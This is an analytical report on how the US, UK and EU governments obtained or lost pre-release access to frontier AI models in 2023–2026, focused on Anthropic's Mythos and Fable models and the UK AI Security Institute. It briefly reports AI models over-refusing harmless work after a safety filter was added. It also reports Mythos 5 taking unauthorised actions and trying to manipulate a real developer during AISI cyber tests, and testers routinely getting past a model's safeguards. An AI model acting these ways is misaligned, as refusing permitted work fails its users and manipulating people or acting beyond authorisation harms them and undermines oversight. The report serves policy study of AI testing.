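Besides the repaired filter, Washington obtained commitments from Anthropic. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick said that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

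Anthropic published a longer list of promises the same day. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, assign technical staff to work alongside the testers, and provide computing power for their research. The reported terms of Lutnick's letter do not explicitly include early access, but the "protocols" for future models could easily cover it. If they do, Anthropic could face a penalty for breaking a promise that no court could enforce.

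Letting the government test Fable 5 before release did not protect Anthropic from the directive. Cooperation alone therefore does not guarantee that a developer will avoid restrictions, although refusing may be riskier. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the officially voluntary route in the June executive order. By September, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick was saying that the administration trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked."

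Officials may also have gained a say in which customers get the companies' models. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partners who receive their most capable models. Until then each company had chosen its own partners. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the report covered additions to Glasswing and to Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme for its cybersecurity model. Approval would go through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Quartz (2026), summarising the same report, describes a central body with authority over which partners could join a model's rollout.

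The White House denied this. According to The Next Web, an official said that companies take part voluntarily and that Washington does not approve AI releases. That denial does not rule out the government vetting the partners. It had done something close to this in June, when Lutnick's letter allowed access to Mythos 5 only for organisations named in an annex and reserved his right to change the list "at any time". The letter shows that the government was willing to choose users for one model in an emergency, but CNBC's claim of a standing rule for two companies rests on unnamed sources.

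The uncertainty matters most outside the United States. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said it would offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. At the start of July, the European Commission was still negotiating for access through Glasswing. Fortune reported that the list of trusted partners under the unpublished August framework remained secret.

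### The senators' objections

The five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration on 3 August conceded that it might have been responding to real security concerns. Their main complaint, in the letter that Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published, was that nobody could predict what the administration would do next. A hospital or allied ministry that builds its systems around an American model needs to know that the model will still be available next month. If Washington can withdraw it without notice and under unpublished standards, cautious customers will keep a Chinese alternative ready, and developers may delay releases or move resources away from frontier work.

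The senators offered two pieces of evidence, but neither was very strong. They pointed out that the share price of a Chinese lab under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the suspension, but they did not show that the suspension caused the rise. They also noted that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in because American models refused too many of its requests. Overcautious safeguards existed before June, but this complaint is still somewhat relevant to the directive because the filter Anthropic added to satisfy the government made Fable 5 refuse more harmless work.

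Others in Trump's camp made the same argument. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned in late June that restricting access would undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The senators wanted Congress to pass a law with public standards. In the meantime, they asked the administration to explain within 30 days how it decides to impose or lift restrictions, how a company can appeal and how allied users will keep their access.

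### A second permission

Before June, a foreign government that wanted to test an American model had to persuade the developer. The directive added US government restrictions to that hurdle. AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the reported terms of the letter made no exception for allies. Anthropic would apparently have needed an American licence to keep the model running for AISI's foreign staff after 12 June.

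In the invented figures from earlier, letting in one more government cost a developer 20, and the large market with a law could exert pressure worth 66 as the second in the queue. If Washington requires a licence and refuses to grant it, a developer that supplies the model anyway risks the host's penalty of 2,000. Even a 5% chance of that penalty adds 100 to the developer's costs, for a total of 120. That is more than 66, so the market regulator no longer gets access. A small state that relied on the usefulness of its tests has even less chance.

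Commerce has not required a licence for these two models since 30 June, so the extra cost depends on how likely developers think Commerce is to reinstate the requirement, an option Lutnick explicitly kept open.

Using this power in June hurt Americans too, because they also lost the models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. The annex to Lutnick's second letter offered a less disruptive method. If officials approve users by name, they can leave out a foreign government while American organisations on the list keep using the models.

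## The United Kingdom: access by voluntary agreement, 2023 to August 2026

Britain hosts neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, and no British law requires a developer to show the government an unreleased model. Yet both companies promised Britain early access in May 2023, more than a year before the US institute signed its first memoranda. By 2026 AISI was testing some of their most capable models before release. Getting to that point took a long time, and the developers set many of the terms.

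### The promises of 2023

In May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and London-based Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he persuaded each of them to let a month-old government task force test their latest models for dangers before release. No government had obtained such a promise before. In June, Sunak announced that the companies would give Britain "early or priority access", though his staff were still working out what that meant.

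His officials first asked for the models' weights. The companies refused, partly because giving them to one government would make it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones. The officials then realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that they should never have made it. From then on, they thought keeping the companies friendly was more important than pressing for deeper access.

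Testing through an interface meant that the models stayed on the companies' computers, where employees might watch the tests. Some researchers worried that a company that knew the questions could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the testers ask it about a harmless one. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one.

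Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparing the 2023 AI summit, explained the government's approach in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He thought governments should at least be able to test a model in whatever form the public would get it. A chat interface is enough for a chatbot, but if a company lets customers train its model further, testers should be able to do so too, and if it publishes the weights, testers should get the full model. This standard is easy for companies to accept, but it doesn't cover what a thief could do with stolen weights.

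Sunak brought in more companies at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union met nine developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the French company Mistral. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) quotes Sunak calling the result a "historic agreement" to test models before and after release.

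The text they agreed on, the chair's statement *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), is weaker than that. It contains no promise by any company to hand over a particular model, and it sets no dates or terms. Governments recognise a role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", and plan to share the results, where they safely can, with countries where people will use the models. Read literally, this makes the United States responsible for testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Britain would receive the results. Another clause preserves the responsibilities of governments in countries where developers deploy their models, so the statement did not rule out British tests.

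Clifford told MPs that the agreement was not law and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Later that month, a bishop asked the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, what sanction a company would face for declining to follow the government's safety suggestions. Camrose replied, in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), that the company might be breaking an existing rule. If it wasn't, its refusal would be evidence that the government needed to regulate quickly.

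### Slow fulfilment

In spring 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had shared a model with AISI before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, noted in its newsletter's summary of the report that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving AISI time to test it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". People at other companies mentioned the risks of leaking trade secrets and delaying releases.

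Meta objected on principle. According to the newsletter, a spokesperson for the company said that an American company like Meta should answer only to American rules. A company with users almost everywhere has reason to worry about facing tests in every jurisdiction. This worry is part of the cost of setting a precedent in the inequality used earlier. Meta's position was also fairly close to the Bletchley statement, which assigns testing mainly to the country where a developer builds the model.

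The newsletter presented the episode as a strong sign that voluntary commitments fail when they conflict with a company's business interests. But it is unclear which commitment the companies had broken. One contributor to the discussion below the newsletter concluded that they had probably violated the spirit of an informal promise but no specific written commitment, which fits the published text. Legal work may also have caused some of the delay. Clifford had told MPs that the access agreements with the first three companies were "hugely complex" and that the two sides were still negotiating them.

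TIME reported that by January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Two people familiar with the Gemini test told the magazine that it found no significant risks that were not already known. Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, about two months before it signed its memorandum with the US institute, so Britain's access to that model was not simply an extension of an existing US agreement.

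The British and American institutes then began to test models together. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) counted their joint tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude among the first real signs of collaboration between such institutes. The testers found that it was better than any other model they had tested at software engineering tasks that might help speed up AI research. They could also "routinely" get around its safeguards.

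AISI cannot certify that a model is safe. Irving told TIME that the science of testing was too weak to rule out every risk, and that with the access AISI then had, some experiments were only possible inside the companies. He did not rule out asking for model weights again if AISI built a team that could use them.

The government has also signed a memorandum with Google DeepMind on joint research. Such an agreement can help government scientists work more closely with a company, but it does not by itself give them a right to examine the company's next model.

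### What the access yielded in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the AI Security Institute published its findings the following Monday in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One set of tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and find hidden text. Mythos Preview did better on these than its predecessors, but each exercise tests only isolated skills.

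Real intruders have to carry out many such steps in sequence. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. According to The Decoder, AISI estimated that human experts would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

In May AISI reported that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time, given nine successes in total. Cooling Tower is better evidence because no model had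 completed it before. The May report also shows that AISI's access extended beyond the first version, which is useful because developers change their models so often.

AISI said it could not be certain that Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had already acted on the findings. In the House of Lords that June, another minister said AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre had advised companies and regulators on what to do. Much of the advice concerned basic precautions, which she said would make the new models less effective for attackers. The government had no legal power over Anthropic, but it could still use the tests to warn possible victims.

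The same debate, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), took place four days after the US government cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The minister told peers that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before release. One peer claimed that AISI had found ways around their safeguards, including weaknesses that might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed the tests but neither confirmed nor denied those findings. The claim could be consistent with Anthropic's statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak, because a narrower technique might unlock only some of those instructions.

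The peer asked the government to give AISI the legal power to delay or prevent a dangerous launch. The minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with the risks in their own sectors.

AISI also tests models after release. Between 25 and 28 July 2026 it ran 122 tests of seven models on two simulated networks, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5, running without safety filters, tried to manipulate a real software developer. Testing without the filters goes beyond the standard Clifford described in 2023, since the public does not get Mythos 5 in that form. OpenAI also gave AISI early access to GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September.

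A full list of these tests is impossible to compile. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it tests or has access to, citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But ministers did name models that April and June, when the news was good for AISI. The public therefore hears more about access that developers granted than about access they refused. AISI also often withholds its findings, and does not always reveal whether a company fixed the problems it found.

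### Google DeepMind as a British asset

Britain may have gained access because it hosts a frontier developer. Google DeepMind began as a London company in 2010 and still has its headquarters there. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* calls it the only leading Western frontier laboratory outside the United States. British law applies to its premises and staff in London, so Parliament could in principle impose duties on it that would be much harder to enforce against a company in San Francisco.

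But its parent company is American, which limits what Britain can do. Google could respond to an unwelcome British law by moving work to its other laboratories. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister and Meta executive, claims in City AM's *UK is of 'marginal relevance'* that no one trains large language models in the United Kingdom. Clegg has a commercial interest in the debate because he sits on the board of Nscale, an AI infrastructure company. If he is right, Britain hosts many of the researchers but not the machines on which Google trains its models. The US government's June directive applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar order to Google might bar its London staff from accessing models on American servers.

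The early record fits the idea of a partial host, since by spring 2024 only Google DeepMind had given AISI a model before launch. But in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving AISI access first. TIME confirmed this in August, when 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating international safety pledges, according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*.

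| Model | Developer | Released | Did AISI have access before release? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Google DeepMind | 2024 | Yes | TIME |
| Claude 3 | Anthropic | 2024 | No | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 2024 | Yes | TIME |
| o1 | OpenAI | 2024 | Yes | TIME |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 2025 | No | *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* |
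| Gemini 3 | Google DeepMind | 2025 | Yes, according to the parliamentary question | Parallel Parliament |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2026 | Yes | Hansard |

These are only the cases that became public, so they cannot establish how often each company cooperates. They show that Google DeepMind's London headquarters did not guarantee the UK access to its models. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) contrasted civil society's doubts about Google DeepMind with the closer relationships that OpenAI and Anthropic were building with testing bodies.

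Hosting Google DeepMind cannot explain Britain's relationships with Anthropic and OpenAI. Those companies would lose nothing if Britain threatened DeepMind's London laboratory, and might even gain from a rival's trouble. The laboratory may still have helped indirectly. AISI has hired prominent researchers from it, which is easier when they already live in London, and DeepMind's cooperation in early 2024 made the companies that had not yet shared a model look worse. These effects make AISI's requests more attractive or harder to refuse, but they don't give Britain legal authority over an American company.

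### Why the American companies agreed

British officials mostly attribute this early access to the expertise of the AI Security Institute (AISI). In the Lords, the minister said developers respect AISI and "that is why it has early access". The government pays for the tests, so companies get a skilled outside team's work and only have to support it. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and in 2023 Camrose put its budget at about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) called it the only well-resourced institute of its kind, though seven other countries had set one up by late 2025. Developers could also expect AISI to still be there for their next model, while continuity was less certain in Washington.

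Expertise cannot explain the original promise, because in May 2023 the task force was a month old and had almost no record to judge. It better explains the later access. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied models only after AISI had hired specialists and built its tests, and The Decoder attributes Britain's access to Mythos Preview, which the EU's bodies lacked, to AISI's staff and its relationships with the companies.

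Clifford gave MPs a more specific reason, the state's knowledge of extreme cyber and biological threats. The task force's advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which connected it to people with that knowledge. The rule against typing in classified information limits how directly testers can use such knowledge, but they can still use it to choose which harmless virus to ask about or to recognise when an answer is dangerously good. The state's knowledge gives a developer a reason to prefer AISI to a private contractor, but that reason is weaker once CAISI can test the same model in a classified environment.

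Reputation probably mattered most at the start. In 2023 the chief executives had just signed a declaration comparing AI's risks to pandemics and nuclear war, so it would have been awkward to refuse a prime minister who believed them and wanted to look at their models. Hassabis and Amodei both publicly welcomed the new institute at Bletchley. OpenAI and Anthropic later mentioned AISI's tests in the documents they published with o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they evidently thought the tests reflected well on them. But a company gets much of this credit when it promises access, which may be one reason the companies took so long to provide it.

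Fear of British legislation seems to have mattered less. In early 2024 Labour, then in opposition, promised to replace the voluntary deal with a legal duty to share test results, according to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*. Labour won the election that summer, but in June 2026 peers were still asking about the promised AI bill. Anthropic still gave AISI two of its most capable models that year. If the companies had cooperated mainly to avoid a law, they should have become less willing as the law became less likely. Even a credible threat of legislation would have had limits because, as TIME points out, the companies could expand or withdraw an industry that British ministers hoped would help the economy.

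British access also depended on American tolerance. At Bletchley, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised that the two countries' institutes would work "in lockstep", and their joint tests made British access useful to Washington too. An American company that opened its models to AISI in 2024 had no reason to think its own government would object. That changed with the June 2026 directive, which apparently made no exception for British testers. Four days later, the British minister could tell the Lords only that the government was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation.

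The invented figures from earlier illustrate how thin the margin may be. When Britain was the first government to ask, its test was worth 24 to the developer and cost 20, so Britain got access without a threat. Once CAISI tests the same model, the British test is worth only 6. But testing together also reduces the extra cost. If both teams work in the same weeks, the British test adds no delay, which removes 10, and the developer has already set a precedent, which removes another 3. If joint work also halves the 4 for staff and computing, the remaining cost is 5, made up of 2 for staff and computing and 3 for leaks. Britain then keeps its access by a margin of 1.

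In the same figures, the host state's penalty is 2,000. If the developer thinks there is a one-in-2,000 chance that Washington will punish it for helping the British, its expected loss is 1, which eliminates the margin. Anthropic did not give AISI early access to its next restricted model, Mythos 5.1, before launching it on 1 September 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

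## September and October 2026: Britain loses early access and regains it

Mythos 5.1 launched on 1 September 2026. About three weeks later, reporters learned that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. By 12 October, the British government had announced that AISI could test the latest models. Much of this account comes from unnamed officials, and the on-the-record statements are incomplete.

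### From the exclusion to the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 alongside Fable 5.1. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5.1 does sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable 5.1 blocks, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations and said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

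The following week the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had. It called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. That claim is too strong, since AISI had also missed early access to Claude 3 in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. But AISI had tested Mythos 5 before its release that June, so it had good reason to expect early access to the next version.

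According to Ticong, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government testers models at several stages of development, along with non-public versions and internal security information. It changed its defences in response to what they found. Without Mythos 5.1, AISI could not contribute in this way before launch, or check Anthropic's claim that the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

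AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the exclusion in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as saying that AISI could still test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". Testing some of the leading models is probably enough to follow what AI can do in general, but it won't reveal a weakness in the safeguards of a model AISI hasn't tested.

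Politico reported the White House request on 24 September. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

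The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had met Trump in New York two days earlier and used the trip to promote AISI as a leader in AI safety.

### Whether the request explains the exclusion

Anthropic has not publicly said why it withheld Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states as fact that the White House request led Anthropic to do so, while Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request. Some British officials already suspected in early September that the request was the reason but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times report.

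The restriction seems to have applied to foreigners in general, and the circumstantial evidence for this is fairly good. Anthropic said it was coordinating wider access with the US government, and the American official claimed that the policy covered every new frontier model. The Indian Express reported in October that AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. A general restriction would count against the suggestion by Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, that Britain might get software earlier if it regulated online speech less.

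Astra complicates this explanation. OpenAI began releasing it two days after Mythos 5.1, and AISI had tested it before release. If the White House had already made its request to both companies, either OpenAI ignored it or US agencies finished with Astra early enough to leave AISI some time. The request may also have come after AISI tested Astra, since the published accounts don't give its date.

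Anthropic might have had its own reasons. In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations. Worry about AISI's test environment could explain keeping a new model out of it for a while, but not why every other foreign organisation had to wait too.

The White House request was much less formal than the June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which the Commerce Department cited legal powers and threatened penalties. Officials asked the two companies to wait, and nobody has published the text of the request or reported a penalty for ignoring it. But Commerce had kept the option of reinstating Anthropic's licence requirement, so Anthropic had reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. An informal request is also harder to challenge in court, because there is no government order to contest.

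Officials asked for a delay rather than a permanent ban, but a delay could easily have the same effect. If US agencies finish their review the day before launch, AISI gets no time to test unless the developer postpones the launch. In the invented figures from earlier, testing alongside CAISI cost the developer only 5, and the British test was worth 6. If AISI has to wait, the developer's costs are 10 for delay, the full 4 for staff and computing, and 3 for leaks. The total of 17 is well above 6, so AISI would lose access even if no developer feared punishment.

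It is unclear how many models the request affected. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, said it covered Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which had launched on 22 September. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

### What came back, and why

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give models to AISI before release. Reuters could not get a comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

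Narayan's example shows little about the reversal, because the reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Argon belongs to neither. He said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but did not say whether it had already received Mythos 5.1. AISI's further study of its July incident, published on 23 October, still examined Mythos 5.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that access returned after 17 days. They count from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. The gap for Mythos 5.1 was at least 40 days, counted from its release.

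The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying with restoring Britain's access, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. This is the most direct explanation anyone has offered, and it fits Narayan's statement that Britain had been working closely with the US government to keep its access. But no published account describes what he offered or which American official changed the policy. The British government also had an interest in presenting the result as its own success.

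In his speech, Narayan also credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which he said had helped ministers and technology executives to talk. The King's role is on the record only through this account, from a minister who had good reason to be gracious. The executives had not imposed the restriction, so if the summit helped, it was probably because some of them then argued Britain's case in Washington.

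The quality of AISI's work may have made that case easier to argue. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, so excluding it deprived American companies of tests that their own government might struggle to replace. But AISI was just as capable in September, when Washington asked developers to make it wait, so its usefulness alone can't explain the change.

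The administration may have softened its general position on safety. Reuters noted that Trump's new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. AISI (2026) says that it improved the security and monitoring of its tests after July, which might have reassured American officials, though nobody has publicly linked this to the reversal. US agencies may simply have finished testing the models they were worried about, but the Telegraph described a change of policy, which a completed review would not have required.

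### The argument over dependence

When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His government accepts some dependence and tries to stay a partner that Washington and the developers want to keep. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* summarises his view that a country is sovereign if it has enough leverage to make its own choices on important technologies, even if it doesn't own every part of them.

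Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects that leverage to fade. He called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He thinks the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so it could see a British-led network of institutes that depend on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Britain regained early access in October, which is some evidence against his prediction, but the two years have not passed.

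Members of Parliament had warned about relying on allies before AISI lost access. On 7 July the House of Commons science committee published a report on technological sovereignty that used the June directive as an example of the risk. The report called for an overall plan and criticised the government for an "opportunistic approach" to international science agreements, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). The previous government had sorted technologies into those Britain should own, develop with others or obtain from abroad. The committee found no mention of that framework in the Labour government's publications.

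Keir Starmer, then the outgoing prime minister, had argued that listing the technologies Britain needed to invest in would reveal its weaknesses to hostile states. The committee replied that secrecy probably hid nothing from Russia or China but left British companies uncertain. Ministers could share sensitive details in confidence with Parliament's intelligence committee. The government credits AISI's access to its expertise, but the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, doubted that scientific expertise would be enough to guarantee access.

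In June a minister told the Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI, with £500 million for British AI firms and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan, according to Hansard. This could give Britain useful companies and more computing power, but it would not give British testers access to American models unless Britain came to supply something that American developers could not easily buy elsewhere. Even if Britain had its own frontier model, AISI would still need to know what American models could do to British hospitals and banks.

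Cavanaugh and Camilleri would reduce the damage from losing access by giving AISI more work besides pre-release tests, little of which depends on seeing a model before its release. They want it to help build a British industry of companies that check AI systems, partly by setting requirements for the firms that check AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify the firms that meet them. They also suggest research on unsolved problems such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do.

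Some of it might also strengthen AISI's position abroad. Several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's software for running tests. This gives AISI goodwill and influence over testing methods. But AISI publishes the code openly, so Britain can't threaten to withhold it from Americans who don't share their models.

AISI may have few staff to spare for new work. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK safety watchdog* (Koopman, 2026) reports that several have been signed off with stress. In a letter to de Zoete on 7 September, Byrne complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a committee's request to meet, and had then offered a date when members were unavailable (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching AISI's technical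 staff, and say a larger role in the industry would need a political decision to widen its remit.

### What a British law could change

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Ministers have resisted giving AISI the power to require testing. In July 2025 the government gave much the same answer as it later gave the Lords, adding that regulation should mostly apply at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That approach covers how a hospital or bank uses a model, but does little to help AISI test the model before release.

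A statute would give AISI the legal authority it lacks. The most obvious version would ban companies from selling a frontier model in Britain until AISI had tested it. Such a law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain. It might have covered the same underlying model through Fable 5.1, the general version, if Parliament had required the underlying model to be tested with its safeguards reduced before any version could be sold.

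The pressure this would create depends on the value of the British market. Britain's economy is roughly a fifth the size of the European Union's. In the earlier invented figures, a large market could impose a loss of 600, so Britain could impose a loss of about 120. If a developer sees a 10% chance of that loss, the law adds 12 (10% of 120) to the 6 that the British test is worth.

| Invented figures, $ million | Cost to the developer | Margin without a British law | Margin with one |
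|---|---|---|---|
| AISI tests alongside CAISI | 5 | +1 | +13 |
| AISI has to wait for the US review | 17 | −11 | +1 |
| AISI tests alongside CAISI, and the developer sees a 5% chance of American punishment | 105 | −99 | −87 |

On these figures, a law would be just enough to secure AISI's access if Washington only insisted on going first, but it would fail against a serious American threat. To outweigh even a 5% chance of the American penalty, Britain would have to convince the developer that the chance of a British penalty was more than 82%.

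The British law would penalise selling an untested model, so a developer that Washington had forbidden to share its model could obey both governments by not selling it in Britain. British customers would lose the product, and AISI would still be unable to test it. Ministers would know this when deciding whether to enforce the law. The developer would know it too, and might put the chance of punishment well below 10%.

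A statute could still help where Washington has no objection. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving AISI early access, and nobody has suggested that the US government was responsible. A legal duty would have given the company a stronger reason to provide access, especially since its headquarters are in London.

The British law could also make informal American pressure harder to apply. A developer with a legal duty to Britain would have a better reason to refuse a request, so Washington might have to issue a formal order, as it did in June. Such an order would expose the administration to lawsuits and questions from Congress about its authority. But if officials issued one anyway, the British law would have led to a ban on testing rather than a delay.

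## What the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand, and when

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a law that can require a developer to give officials access to a model. The AI Act, adopted in June 2024, applies to companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission can demand deeper access than AISI is known to have had by agreement, but with few exceptions its powers apply only once the developer first supplies the model in the EU.

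### When a model comes under the Act

For general-purpose models, the trigger is "placing on the market", which Article 3 defines as first making a model available in the Union. A company makes a model available when it supplies it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The wording comes from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes marked. A company that lets one European bank try a model for free as part of a commercial programme has therefore probably placed it on the market, even though the public cannot use it yet.

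Before that point, Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity". A recital in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, extends the exemption to testing of products that a company intends to sell. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*, excludes models that a developer is still using for research, development or prototyping before launch. The *Frequently Asked Questions* published by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also treats testing before launch as outside the rules.

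### What developers owe the AI Office

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others. Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the condition, or once the developer knows that it will. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, explains that this duty begins when a developer knows it is developing such a model. The Commission can therefore learn about a frontier model months before launch, but the notification does not give it a chance to test the model.

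Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* lists duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Developers must also protect the model against theft. They evaluate the model themselves or hire someone to do it, and Article 55 does not require them to submit it to a government laboratory.

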